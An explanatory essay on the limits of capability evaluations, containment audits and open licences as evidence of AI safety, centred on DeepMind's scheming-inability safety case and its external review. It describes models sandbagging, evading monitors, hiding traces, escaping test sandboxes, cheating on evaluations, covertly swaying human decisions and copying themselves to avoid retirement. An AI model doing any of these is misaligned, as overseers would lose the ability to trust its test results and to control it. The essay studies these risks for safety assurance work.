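# What capability evaluations, audits and open licences can and cannot establish about AI safety

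## Three kinds of evidence and the claims they bear on

Companies that build large AI models, governments that oversee them and organisations that buy them must decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, sell or give away. Much of the evidence they use is of three kinds. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do on set tasks. A containment audit checks whether the technical limits around a model, such as isolated machines and blocked network access, exist as described and hold against an attacker of stated ability. A licence is the legal text under which a developer passes a model on to other people. Each bears on a different question, but people can easily use the answer to one question as the answer to another. They may worry less about containment because a model scored low on a test, or assume that someone has checked a model because its licence is permissive.

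A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Many commercial developers keep their models' weights on servers they control, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

### Evaluation, audit and licence

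A firm choosing a coding assistant might run a capability evaluation by giving three candidate models the same fifty bugs from its own software and counting how many each one fixes. Evaluations that matter for safety work the same way, with simulated break-ins or questions about dangerous biology in place of the bugs. The result has the form *model M, elicited in way E, scored s on tasks T*. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. E covers many choices, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes among them how testers access the model, its settings, the tools it may use, its budget of text or queries and the style of prompt. Changing any of these may change s even if the model stays the same.

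A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests give a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got everything out of the model. They give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that hands a model its tools and feeds results back to it, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several.

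They are equally sceptical about some other uses of evaluations. A dangerous skill might appear at the same time as the harmless precursor that developers hope will warn them of it. Behaviour under test cannot settle how a model would behave elsewhere, because a model that detects the test may behave well only while it lasts, or may deliberately underperform ("sandbag"). Evaluations also cover only the dangers that testers have thought of.

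Barnett and Thiergart allow, however, that an evaluation could in principle be sufficient where the worry is misuse by people, because the testers only need to find more of what the model can do than attackers will. Testers may have that advantage if they can fine-tune the model, or use a version without safety training, while everybody else has only a monitored API. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers are on roughly the same footing as the testers. Even with the advantage, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any current evaluation meets the standard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that clean results are real evidence of safety where the harm would be common, but nearly none where it would be very rare. A model's failure at a task therefore doesn't prove that it can't do the task, but it is some evidence, about as strong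 as the testers' attempt to elicit the capability.

In a containment audit, a security engineer might examine the sandbox, the walled-off machine on which a company's coding assistant runs the programs it writes. She tries to open an outside web page from it, reads the firewall rules and looks for stray passwords. Her finding has the form *boundary W, in configuration K, held against attackers of ability A up to date t*. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that a containment argument be specific to one configuration and state the tools, privileges, routes out to the network, threat model and a measured or justified bound on escape.

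Part of her work is inspection, such as checking whether a route to the internet is open or closed. Even basic checks like this matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in which models got out of test environments that should have isolated them, and at two of the three companies the cause was a misconfiguration. The rest of her work is testing. As with other tests, one escape proves the boundary is weak, but a hundred failed attempts prove only that those attackers did not get out. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that isolation mechanisms can establish that a system is isolated, but other claims about the system need further evidence.

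The engineer may work for the developer or for an outside body. In a third-party assessment, outsiders examine a developer's models, controls or conduct within an agreed scope, which can cover much more than the sandbox. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" to mean verifying a company's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, a much larger task than a containment audit. They warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from one component examined in isolation.

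A start-up can build a model released under the MIT License into a paid product without asking permission. *The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software "without restriction", provided that copies keep the copyright and permission notices. It supplies the software "as is" and disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose. A licence thus sets out what the holder may do and must do. No term of the MIT License describes what a model can do or where it runs, and the warranty disclaimer comes closest to addressing quality.

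MIT and Apache 2.0 are open licences, which let anyone use, change and share a model. Some developers add use restrictions, which are terms or attached policies that forbid certain uses, such as writing malware. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 61.5% had an open-source one and 12.1% had one with use restrictions. The paper calls tools for checking whether people follow these restrictions "severely lacking".

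### Five claims

Suppose a hospital worries that a model will help someone break into its network. At least five different claims might reassure the hospital, and the word "safe" covers all of them.

1. The model cannot do it. However people prompt it, within stated limits, it lacks the skill. This is an inability claim.
2. The model will not do it. It may have the skill, but it reliably declines.
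3. The model cannot reach the means. It runs somewhere with no path to the hospital, or to the tools for an attack.
4. Its users will be stopped. A filter blocks the request, or the developer closes the account in time.
5. Its users are forbidden. A licence or policy makes the attack a breach of terms.

If the model cannot cause a particular harm, the hospital does not need any of the other four claims to protect it from that harm. "Will not" holds only if no user can persuade the model to help. "Cannot reach" and "will be stopped" describe the model's surroundings, and hold only while those surroundings stay the same. "Forbidden" does not establish what will happen, and a person who plans to attack a hospital has already decided to ignore a more serious prohibition than a licence term. Developers' safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules) support "will not" and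 "will be stopped" but leave the model's ability mostly unchanged.

### Safety cases and linking assumptions

A full safety claim is more specific than any of the five. It states that a given system, used in a given setting, will not cause a given harm above a stated level. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power defend such claims with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them. That argument nearly always needs a linking assumption, a premise that the evidence does not show and without which the claim does not follow.

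*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. The first three correspond to reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber could be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or not be someone who steals (trustworthiness). The fourth type, deference, relies on the judgement of a credible adviser. For advanced AI, this would be another AI system.

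To make an inability argument, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, first lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm if the model were unrestricted. It then designs proxy tasks, safer stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real thing, and shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning brings out hidden ability, that the model will not gain the skill during the period of use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the real attackers. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments practical and potentially strong, provided the model falls far short of the danger. Their example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early and weak language model. Barnett and Thiergart are less generous and reject upper bounds altogether.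 The two positions are still fairly close, because a wide margin makes the assumption about elicitation easier to believe, since the testers would have to have missed a great deal, but does not prove a ceiling on ability.

Control arguments repeat the same steps with restrictions in place, to test whether users or the model could get round them. They also require the weights to be secure. Trustworthiness arguments rest on tests of the model's behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, and on the assumption that it will behave the same way in use. That assumption can fail because real users try harder than the testers did, or because a rare input triggers behaviour that the tests didn't sample.

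"Cannot" is the conclusion of an inability argument, and "will not" is the conclusion of a trustworthiness argument. "Cannot reach" and "will be stopped" are both conclusions of control arguments. "Forbidden" has no category of its own, but Clymer and colleagues mention terms of service among the assumptions about deployment that the developer must justify, such as the assumption that companies with fine-tuning access will follow those terms. This placement seems right, because a rule can enter a safety case once somebody has given a reason to think people will obey it.

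Inability is the argument developers know best how to make, but it is also the one that will stop working soonest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on it and that later ones will be unable to use it as models cross dangerous thresholds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the point to control arguments, which also depend on the model staying below some level of skill.

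The table below gives the assumption needed to link each of the three kinds of evidence to each of the five claims. The top left cell follows *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which names comprehensive threat modelling, valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation as the core assumptions behind tests of existing models.

| Claim | Capability evaluation | Containment audit | Licence |
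|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Supports it if testers considered every relevant route to the harm, the tasks stand in for those routes, elicitation was as good as any attacker's will be, and nobody adds the skill later | No bearing: walls leave skill as it was | No bearing |
| The model will not do it | Supports it by way of "cannot"; otherwise only if the model behaves in use as it does under test | Supports it only if good conduct inside the walls continues outside them | No bearing |
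| The model cannot reach the means | Supports it if every way out demands a skill that the tests covered and the model lacks | Supports it if configuration K is still in place and the model is no abler than A | Supports it only if the licence limits where the model may run and holders comply |
| Its users will be stopped | Supports it if the tests ran with safeguards on, testers tried as hard as real users, and users cannot take the safeguards off | Supports it if users can get at the model only through the audited boundary | Supports it if somebody notices breaches and has the power to end them |
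| Its users are forbidden | No bearing | No bearing | Settles it if the licence has such a term and the term binds the user in question |

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and should halt development where the defence fails. They acknowledge that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would stop a lot of work. Someone who opposes halting development could still want the assumptions published, because readers could then challenge specific ones, such as "we assume our testers were as good as the attackers".

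### How one kind of evidence undoes another

Traditional safety cases could treat the certified system as fixed until the next design change. Lee and colleagues explain that this fails for AI because fine-tuning and new prompts change a model's behaviour, an outside supplier may update it without notice, and people discover its abilities after training. As a result, new evidence of one kind can make an earlier finding of another kind out of date.

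If the model itself might break out of the engineer's sandbox, a capability evaluation measures the ability A in her finding, and a higher score for the next model also bears on the sandbox. The old finding no longer covers the case, even though the firewall hasn't changed. Better scaffolding can have the same effect without a new model, as the jump from 5% to 71% suggests. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically when a condition fails. For a sandbox, an obvious condition is a limit on the tested ability of whatever runs inside it. This is circular, though, because the tests that would show a model to be above the limit also run in a sandbox, sometimes with ordinary safeguards turned down so that the model shows its full ability. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* lists a tested protocol for such evaluations, with stopping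 conditions, among the things the field still lacks.

Publishing a model's weights removes the boundary that a containment audit examines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews an existing set of risk protocols and finds that many assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor use or roll a release back. The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrasting case in which the developer could roll a release back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. If the weights had been published, OpenAI could have stopped offering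 the new version, but copies would have stayed in use. A filter shipped with the weights is no substitute for these controls, since the user can switch it off. Publication therefore makes the prerequisite of every control argument in a safety case false.

Permission to modify a model limits what an evaluation of it can establish. The M in the test result was one model. Under an open licence, the relevant M also includes everything people may lawfully turn that model into, and nobody has tested most of those versions because they do not exist yet. The download makes modification possible, and criminals will modify the model with or without permission, but the licence invites honest developers to fine-tune it and pass the results on. Their changes matter too because, as Tse and colleagues note, fine-tuning on harmless and commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.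 Deliberate removal is also common. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

How much wider the set becomes depends on the model. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to pose most of the risk at the frontier. Openness also produces evidence, because outside researchers can attack the model with the tools real adversaries would use and check the developer's claims about it. This evidence is useful, but much of it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, unless the developer gives some of those researchers access beforehand.

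### An invented example

A company has trained a new model. The model failed all 300 attack tasks in its evaluation, from finding a flaw in a program to taking over a small simulated network. The company's sandbox passed its last containment check eight months ago, with an older model inside. Management plans to publish the weights under the MIT License next month, and a memo to the board says that the model "has been shown to be safe".

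Before the release, customers use the model through the company's API. The 300 failures directly show that this model, elicited in this way, did none of these tasks. That is a respectable number of trials, since by Kaur's arithmetic 299 independent clean trials are just enough to keep the chance of passing a model that does harm once in a hundred tries below 5%. Concluding that the model cannot do the tasks still requires the premises in the table. The company may fairly claim that its customers could not get such attacks out of the model if the testers fine-tuned it for attacks and outsiders can only send it prompts, but not if the testers just typed in each task once and recorded the result.

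A capability evaluation supports the claim that a model will not do something only by showing that it cannot. A model that fails a task has not refused to do it, and if it failed deliberately, which is known as sandbagging, its score of zero is a reason to worry about its conduct.

The board could reasonably infer that a model which cannot attack a simulated network cannot break out of a sandbox either, so the old check of the sandbox still holds. But "cannot reach" would then depend on the same assumption as "cannot", which is that the testers elicited the model's full abilities. If they missed something, both claims fail. A new inspection of the sandbox would give the board some evidence that does not depend on the model's abilities, because even a very capable model cannot use a closed network route.

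Stopping misusers depends on the company's filters and account checks, and the memo includes no evidence from tests of these. The board can find out whether misuse is forbidden by reading the API's terms of service.

After the release, "cannot" has to hold for the model and every fine-tuned version of it, in any scaffolding. The 300 failures do not establish that. They would go a good part of the way if the company had fine-tuned the model on attack demonstrations and it had still failed by a wide margin. Casper and colleagues regard tests on deliberately modified versions as necessary for judging the real risk of an open-weight model. "Will not" holds at most for copies that nobody has retrained. "Cannot reach" is now false as a general claim, because people will run the model on machines with an ordinary internet connection. The company can no longer stop anybody, although police, hosting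 firms and the hospital's own defenders still might. The MIT License does not forbid any use, though breaking into a hospital remains a crime.

So the release leaves the board with little to rely on from its own side except an inability claim, and its existing test does not fully support that claim. The missing test involves training the model to attack things, so the company will still want a secure sandbox. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse an open release. The company can still publish after taking an extra month to repair the sandbox and test fine-tuned versions, but if it publishes first and the tests then go badly, it cannot recall the copies.

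## Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme

The board's inability claim in that example rested on 300 failed tasks. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a far more careful inability argument about a real model, its own Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues). The argument concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A year later, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presented an outside team's step-by-step critique of the argument.

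### Two skills a schemer would need

The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth on a par with the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and where it is running and can use those facts. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these skills. If both claims hold, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

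DeepMind considered sabotage of code, research and decisions. To hide a flaw in monitoring software that engineers asked it to write, for example, a model would need enough awareness to work out that the code guards something and that people will read it, and enough stealth to write a flaw that those people miss. DeepMind set the level of stealth required by comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight of staff has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

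An argument about the model's motives would have been harder to support. Researchers usually measure how models are inclined to behave by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to the behaviour of an AI agent, a model that acts through tools. DeepMind did not need such answers, because it assumed the worst about the model's aims and considered only whether the model could act on them.

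*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) had already framed the question as the probability of an unacceptable outcome given that the AI will scheme. It also shows that some inabilities can be established without testing. For example, anyone who knows GPT-2's architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio. Nobody can tell from Gemini's design how stealthy it is, so DeepMind had to test it.

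A single cause, such as sandbagging, could spoil both sets of tests, so the "at least one" in the second branch may add little safety margin. Two sets that each had a one in ten chance of missing a skill would both miss it in only one case in a hundred if the misses were independent, but in close to one in ten if they had a single cause. Barrett and Bloomfield returned to the argument with other co-authors in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which lists this shared dependence on one method among the most serious open objections.

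### What DeepMind tested

Five of the tasks test stealth. In one, the model must spot an opportunity for subversion, take it and hide the traces. In another, it must phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system doesn't flag it. The other three are a long exercise in strategic rule-breaking, a task about patterns of oversight, and a task in which the model tries to sway people's decisions without their noticing.

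Eleven tasks test situational awareness. In nine, the model can finish its assignment only if it realises it must change a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

DeepMind compared the model with people on the same stealth tasks, and the safety case requires the model to do worse than they did. For awareness, DeepMind set a pass rate and counted a model below it as lacking the skill. It called the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to treat the human results, which were few and noisy, cautiously.

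Gemini 2.5 Pro performed weakly on the tasks about hiding traces and evading the monitor. In the awareness tasks, current models did not reliably discover and lift the hidden restrictions. The other stealth results were less reassuring. Models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, and according to Barrett and colleagues, the comparison with humans goes against DeepMind's argument on two of the five tasks. The reviewers count the decision task and the oversight task as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

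### How much a clean run proves

These results are mixed, but how much would it prove if a model had failed every test? Here, a run of trials is "clean" if the behaviour that testers fear never appears, and each appearance is a "hit".

If the behaviour turns up in a fraction p of trials, the chance of missing it once is 1 − p, and the chance of a clean run of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who accept a 5% risk of being fooled want the value of p at which this chance is exactly 0.05:

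(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of 300 trials therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence. For p = 1%, the exact solution is n = 298.07, which rounds up to the 299 trials in the board's example.

If the eleven tasks were a random sample of the situations in which awareness might matter, and a model had failed all of them, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of those situations in which it would succeed would be 24%. The reviewers think the eleven tasks amount to about three distinct tests, which would raise the bound to 63%. Running each task a hundred times would measure the model's success rate on that task precisely, but testers would learn nothing about situations that the suite leaves out.

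A 95% bound is also easy to misread. It does not mean that the true rate is below 1% with a probability of 95%. It means that a model with a rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this result. To say how far a clean run should change anyone's mind, testers need a second rate to compare with the first. Kaur compares an elevated rate p₁ with an acceptable rate p₀ through the likelihood ratio

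[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Her main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench test set, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who gave the elevated rate a 50% chance would lower that only to 44% after 520 clean results. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the same results would lower the estimate from 50% to about 7%. The evidence is stronger in this case because a behaviour that common would probably have appeared in 520 prompts.

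Kaur concludes from this that at the lower pair of rates a single hit is stronger evidence than a clean run, since a hit multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54 and a clean run divides them by only 1.30. At 1% the order reverses, and a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of one hit. The calculation is right, but at 1% both results point towards the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five hits in 520 trials and a model with a 0.5% rate about two and a half, so a single hit fits the lower rate better. As Kaur notes, this happens at any elevated rate above about 0.27%. A clean run outweighs a hit that points the other way only in a narrow band of elevated rates, between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%.

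The points above concern how often a model does something. DeepMind claims that its model can't scheme, so one reproducible success at scheming would refute the claim.

The table gives the number of clean, independent trials Kaur calculates for different purposes. The last three rows compare each rate with half that rate.

| What the clean run should achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
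|---|---|---|---|
| A model at this rate has less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A regulator can work out which row applies. For example, a regulator who starts from even odds that the model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last row.

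Kaur then checks eight existing test suites against these numbers. The largest has 2,100 items and the smallest 250. Seven have enough items for the 299 trials needed at a harm rate of 1%, but none has enough for the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, the suites' chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59%. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to raise that chance to 80%.

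Kaur's audit is cruder than her algebra, because she takes only the size of each suite from the suite itself and assumes the harm rates. One of the eight suites measures whether models refuse harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz, so a single scale does not suit them all. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur claims no mathematical novelty. Readers can check the formulas by hand, and calculating the figures above gives the values she reports.

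Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a hypothesis test. A policy sets a rate p₀, and testers use the number of successes k in n trials to decide whether they can conclude that the true rate is below p₀. This version needs only one rate, and it allows a few successes if n is large enough. The paper also gives a sequential procedure, in which testers weigh the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is sufficient. When the capability is absent, this procedure uses up to 40% fewer trials on average. Like Kaur, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find fault with published work. Several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability as absent had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them.

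Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. A developer who checks twenty dangers, each with a 5% risk of wrongly declaring it absent, is quite likely to get at least one wrong. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by twenty, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each danger from 299 to 597. This is compatible with the advice in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which deals with experiments on whether AI helps people do harm, that such corrections should be lenient because strict ones can hide real risks. In those experiments the default assumption is that the AI makes no difference, so a strict correction makes it harder to report a danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the capability is present, so being strict means requiring more evidence before reporting that a model is safe.

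### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that trials are independent. But real test sets contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics and finds that, with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 within families, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Developers can also leave it unclear what counts as a trial. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. It had drawn five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is what users would experience.

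The trials also have to resemble real use. Kaur found that the prompts in two standard test sets resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble ordinary users' queries. They may still be close to what attackers send, but she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The gap may be wider for agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of an email revealing that the company will retire a model's weights tomorrow. A questionnaire would tell the model this outright and ask whether it would copy itself, whereas an agent would have to notice the email among messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and office chatter. They are writing about inclinations and concede that their evidence is preliminary, but the point also applies to awareness. A model might miss a clue in an artificial task but notice it after weeks of work with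 access to its own notes, or the reverse.

Poor elicitation also produces clean runs. Kaur recommends checking for it with a positive control, in which the same procedure is run on a model known to have the skill. Suppose an expert's full campaign brings out the skill nine times in ten in such a model and one time in ten in an acceptable model. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the tested model is unacceptable by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials for the same reduction at a rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the last. Kaur says developers often build suitable reference models but almost never publish the success rate on them.

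Sandbagging is a bigger problem than any of these because extra trials do not help. Suppose a dangerous model has a chance s of recognising the test and deliberately failing every trial. It then produces a clean run with probability at least s, however many trials we run, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below s. If s is 20%, even a clean run of three million trials reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a factor of five.

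For most skills, testers can answer the sandbagging objection by showing that the model isn't aware enough to know when it is being tested. DeepMind can't use that answer, because awareness is one of the things it was testing. It also can't answer that the model wouldn't want to deceive its testers, because the argument is supposed to hold even if the model's aims are bad. DeepMind acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found that the company had taken no measures against it.

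The evidence that models can tell when they are being tested has become harder to dismiss. Kaur cites work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can strategically underperform, though it doesn't establish how often they do. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company's preliminary account was that the models had obtained information that helped them cheat. Cheating of this kind aims to raise a score, while sandbagging aims to lower it, but both require a model to act on the fact that it is being scored.

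### The external review

The review took six people about a day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from conventional safety engineering that requires reviewers to set out the safety case step by step and look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step if left unresolved. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then worked out its own routes to severe harm and asked whether each test result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had the chance to comment on a draft. The published review includes no reply from the company.

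The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument, the thought behind the tests and DeepMind's decision to make them public. They also found the paper unusually open about its weak points, and DeepMind had listed many of the defeaters itself. They judged that the stealth tasks gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't reliably as stealthy as the best humans on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They judged the evidence on awareness the same way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

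The reviewers objected first to the wording. The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant the AI laboratory or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had relied on the argument when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as exploratory research.

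The reviewers then rejected the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the stronger evidence against the premise. It shows that ordinary checks can let a very harmful change through. But both incidents were accidents, and a saboteur would have to arrange for a flaw that does damage and also gets past review. How much skill that would take is an open question, and DeepMind offered a short analogy with employees instead of the threat modelling and examples promised in its diagram.

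The reviewers also objected to the claim that a model could not scheme if it lacked at least one of the two skills. A model's prompt, memory or tools may supply facts it could not have worked out alone, and the software around it can chain together steps that each look harmless. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show the model lacks both skills. They also wanted tests of the whole system that employees would use, because DeepMind had mainly tested the model on its own.

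The team then wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. In the first, they criticise the use of evaluations. Besides raising sandbagging and the narrowness of the suite, they point out that the awareness tests record only actions, so the tests cannot distinguish an unaware model from one that is aware but does nothing. They also note that engineers of conventional systems that could cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. The team concludes that a developer also needs other kinds of evidence, whereas DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests.

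The second counter-case concerns human oversight. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can realistically review, and many copies of one model may share the same fault. Reviewers get tired and come to trust the systems' work. In DeepMind's own decision task, models swayed people up to 56% of the time, so they could sway overseers too. Relying on oversight also makes it less clear what kind of argument this is. Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind had in effect written a control argument, because its claim about stealth holds only if the overseers are good enough.

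In the third, the reviewers argue that testing a product is never enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. Results for one version may not hold for the next if nobody controls changes. A model that helps write the testing software could corrupt it. Commercial pressure may weaken oversight unless somebody has the authority to stop a release.

None of the counter-cases tries to show that severe harm will happen, and all of them hold DeepMind to the standard of a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant its paper as research, the complaints about missing hazard logs and numerical risk targets matter much less. The weak link between the tests and the claim is a problem either way. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to a failing specific to DeepMind.

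### Whether the argument still applies

DeepMind meant the argument to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months, so it expired no later than the autumn of 2025. The company could run the same tests on a newer model, but the argument would apply only if that model also failed them.

Commercial development makes the inability argument less likely to hold each year. The reviewers say that developers want their models to plan, and to understand what other people know and what situation the models themselves are in, because these abilities make better products. Clymer and colleagues, early writers on safety cases, reasoned in 2024 that an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably already have some of the dangerous capabilities. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers a well-supported inability argument good enough for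 systems of low capability, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds.

By August 2026 Barrett and colleagues had concluded that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the July incident. That evidence comes from another company's models and does not prove that any Gemini model could do the same, but it does shift the burden of proof. In 2025 a developer could assume that frontier models lacked awareness and use tests to confirm it. A developer who makes that claim now has to establish it for the particular model, with tests that would still work if the model recognised them.

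The argument was of limited use to Google's customers even while it was current. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a hypothetical robot manufacturer that wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The safety case assumed Google's internal oversight, which customers don't get with the model. The manufacturer also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Barrett and colleagues eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing better controls.

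For the strongest models, developers would have to argue from control or trustworthiness instead. Barrett and colleagues know of no published safety case showing that a frontier model is safe in any setting because its aims are good.

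## Biology tests and the decisions to add safeguards

DeepMind set out to show that its model lacked a dangerous skill. In the same month, May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because its tests no longer gave it good grounds for saying that the model couldn't help an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user. Neither company had shown that its model could provide such help.

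### From a test score to an attack

Biology tests measure how well a model answers written questions about laboratory work, which is several steps removed from the harm that worries people. Linking a good score to that harm requires three assumptions: that the model can help somebody whose experiment has gone wrong, that a novice with that help could succeed in the laboratory, and that a novice who succeeded there could go on to carry out an attack.

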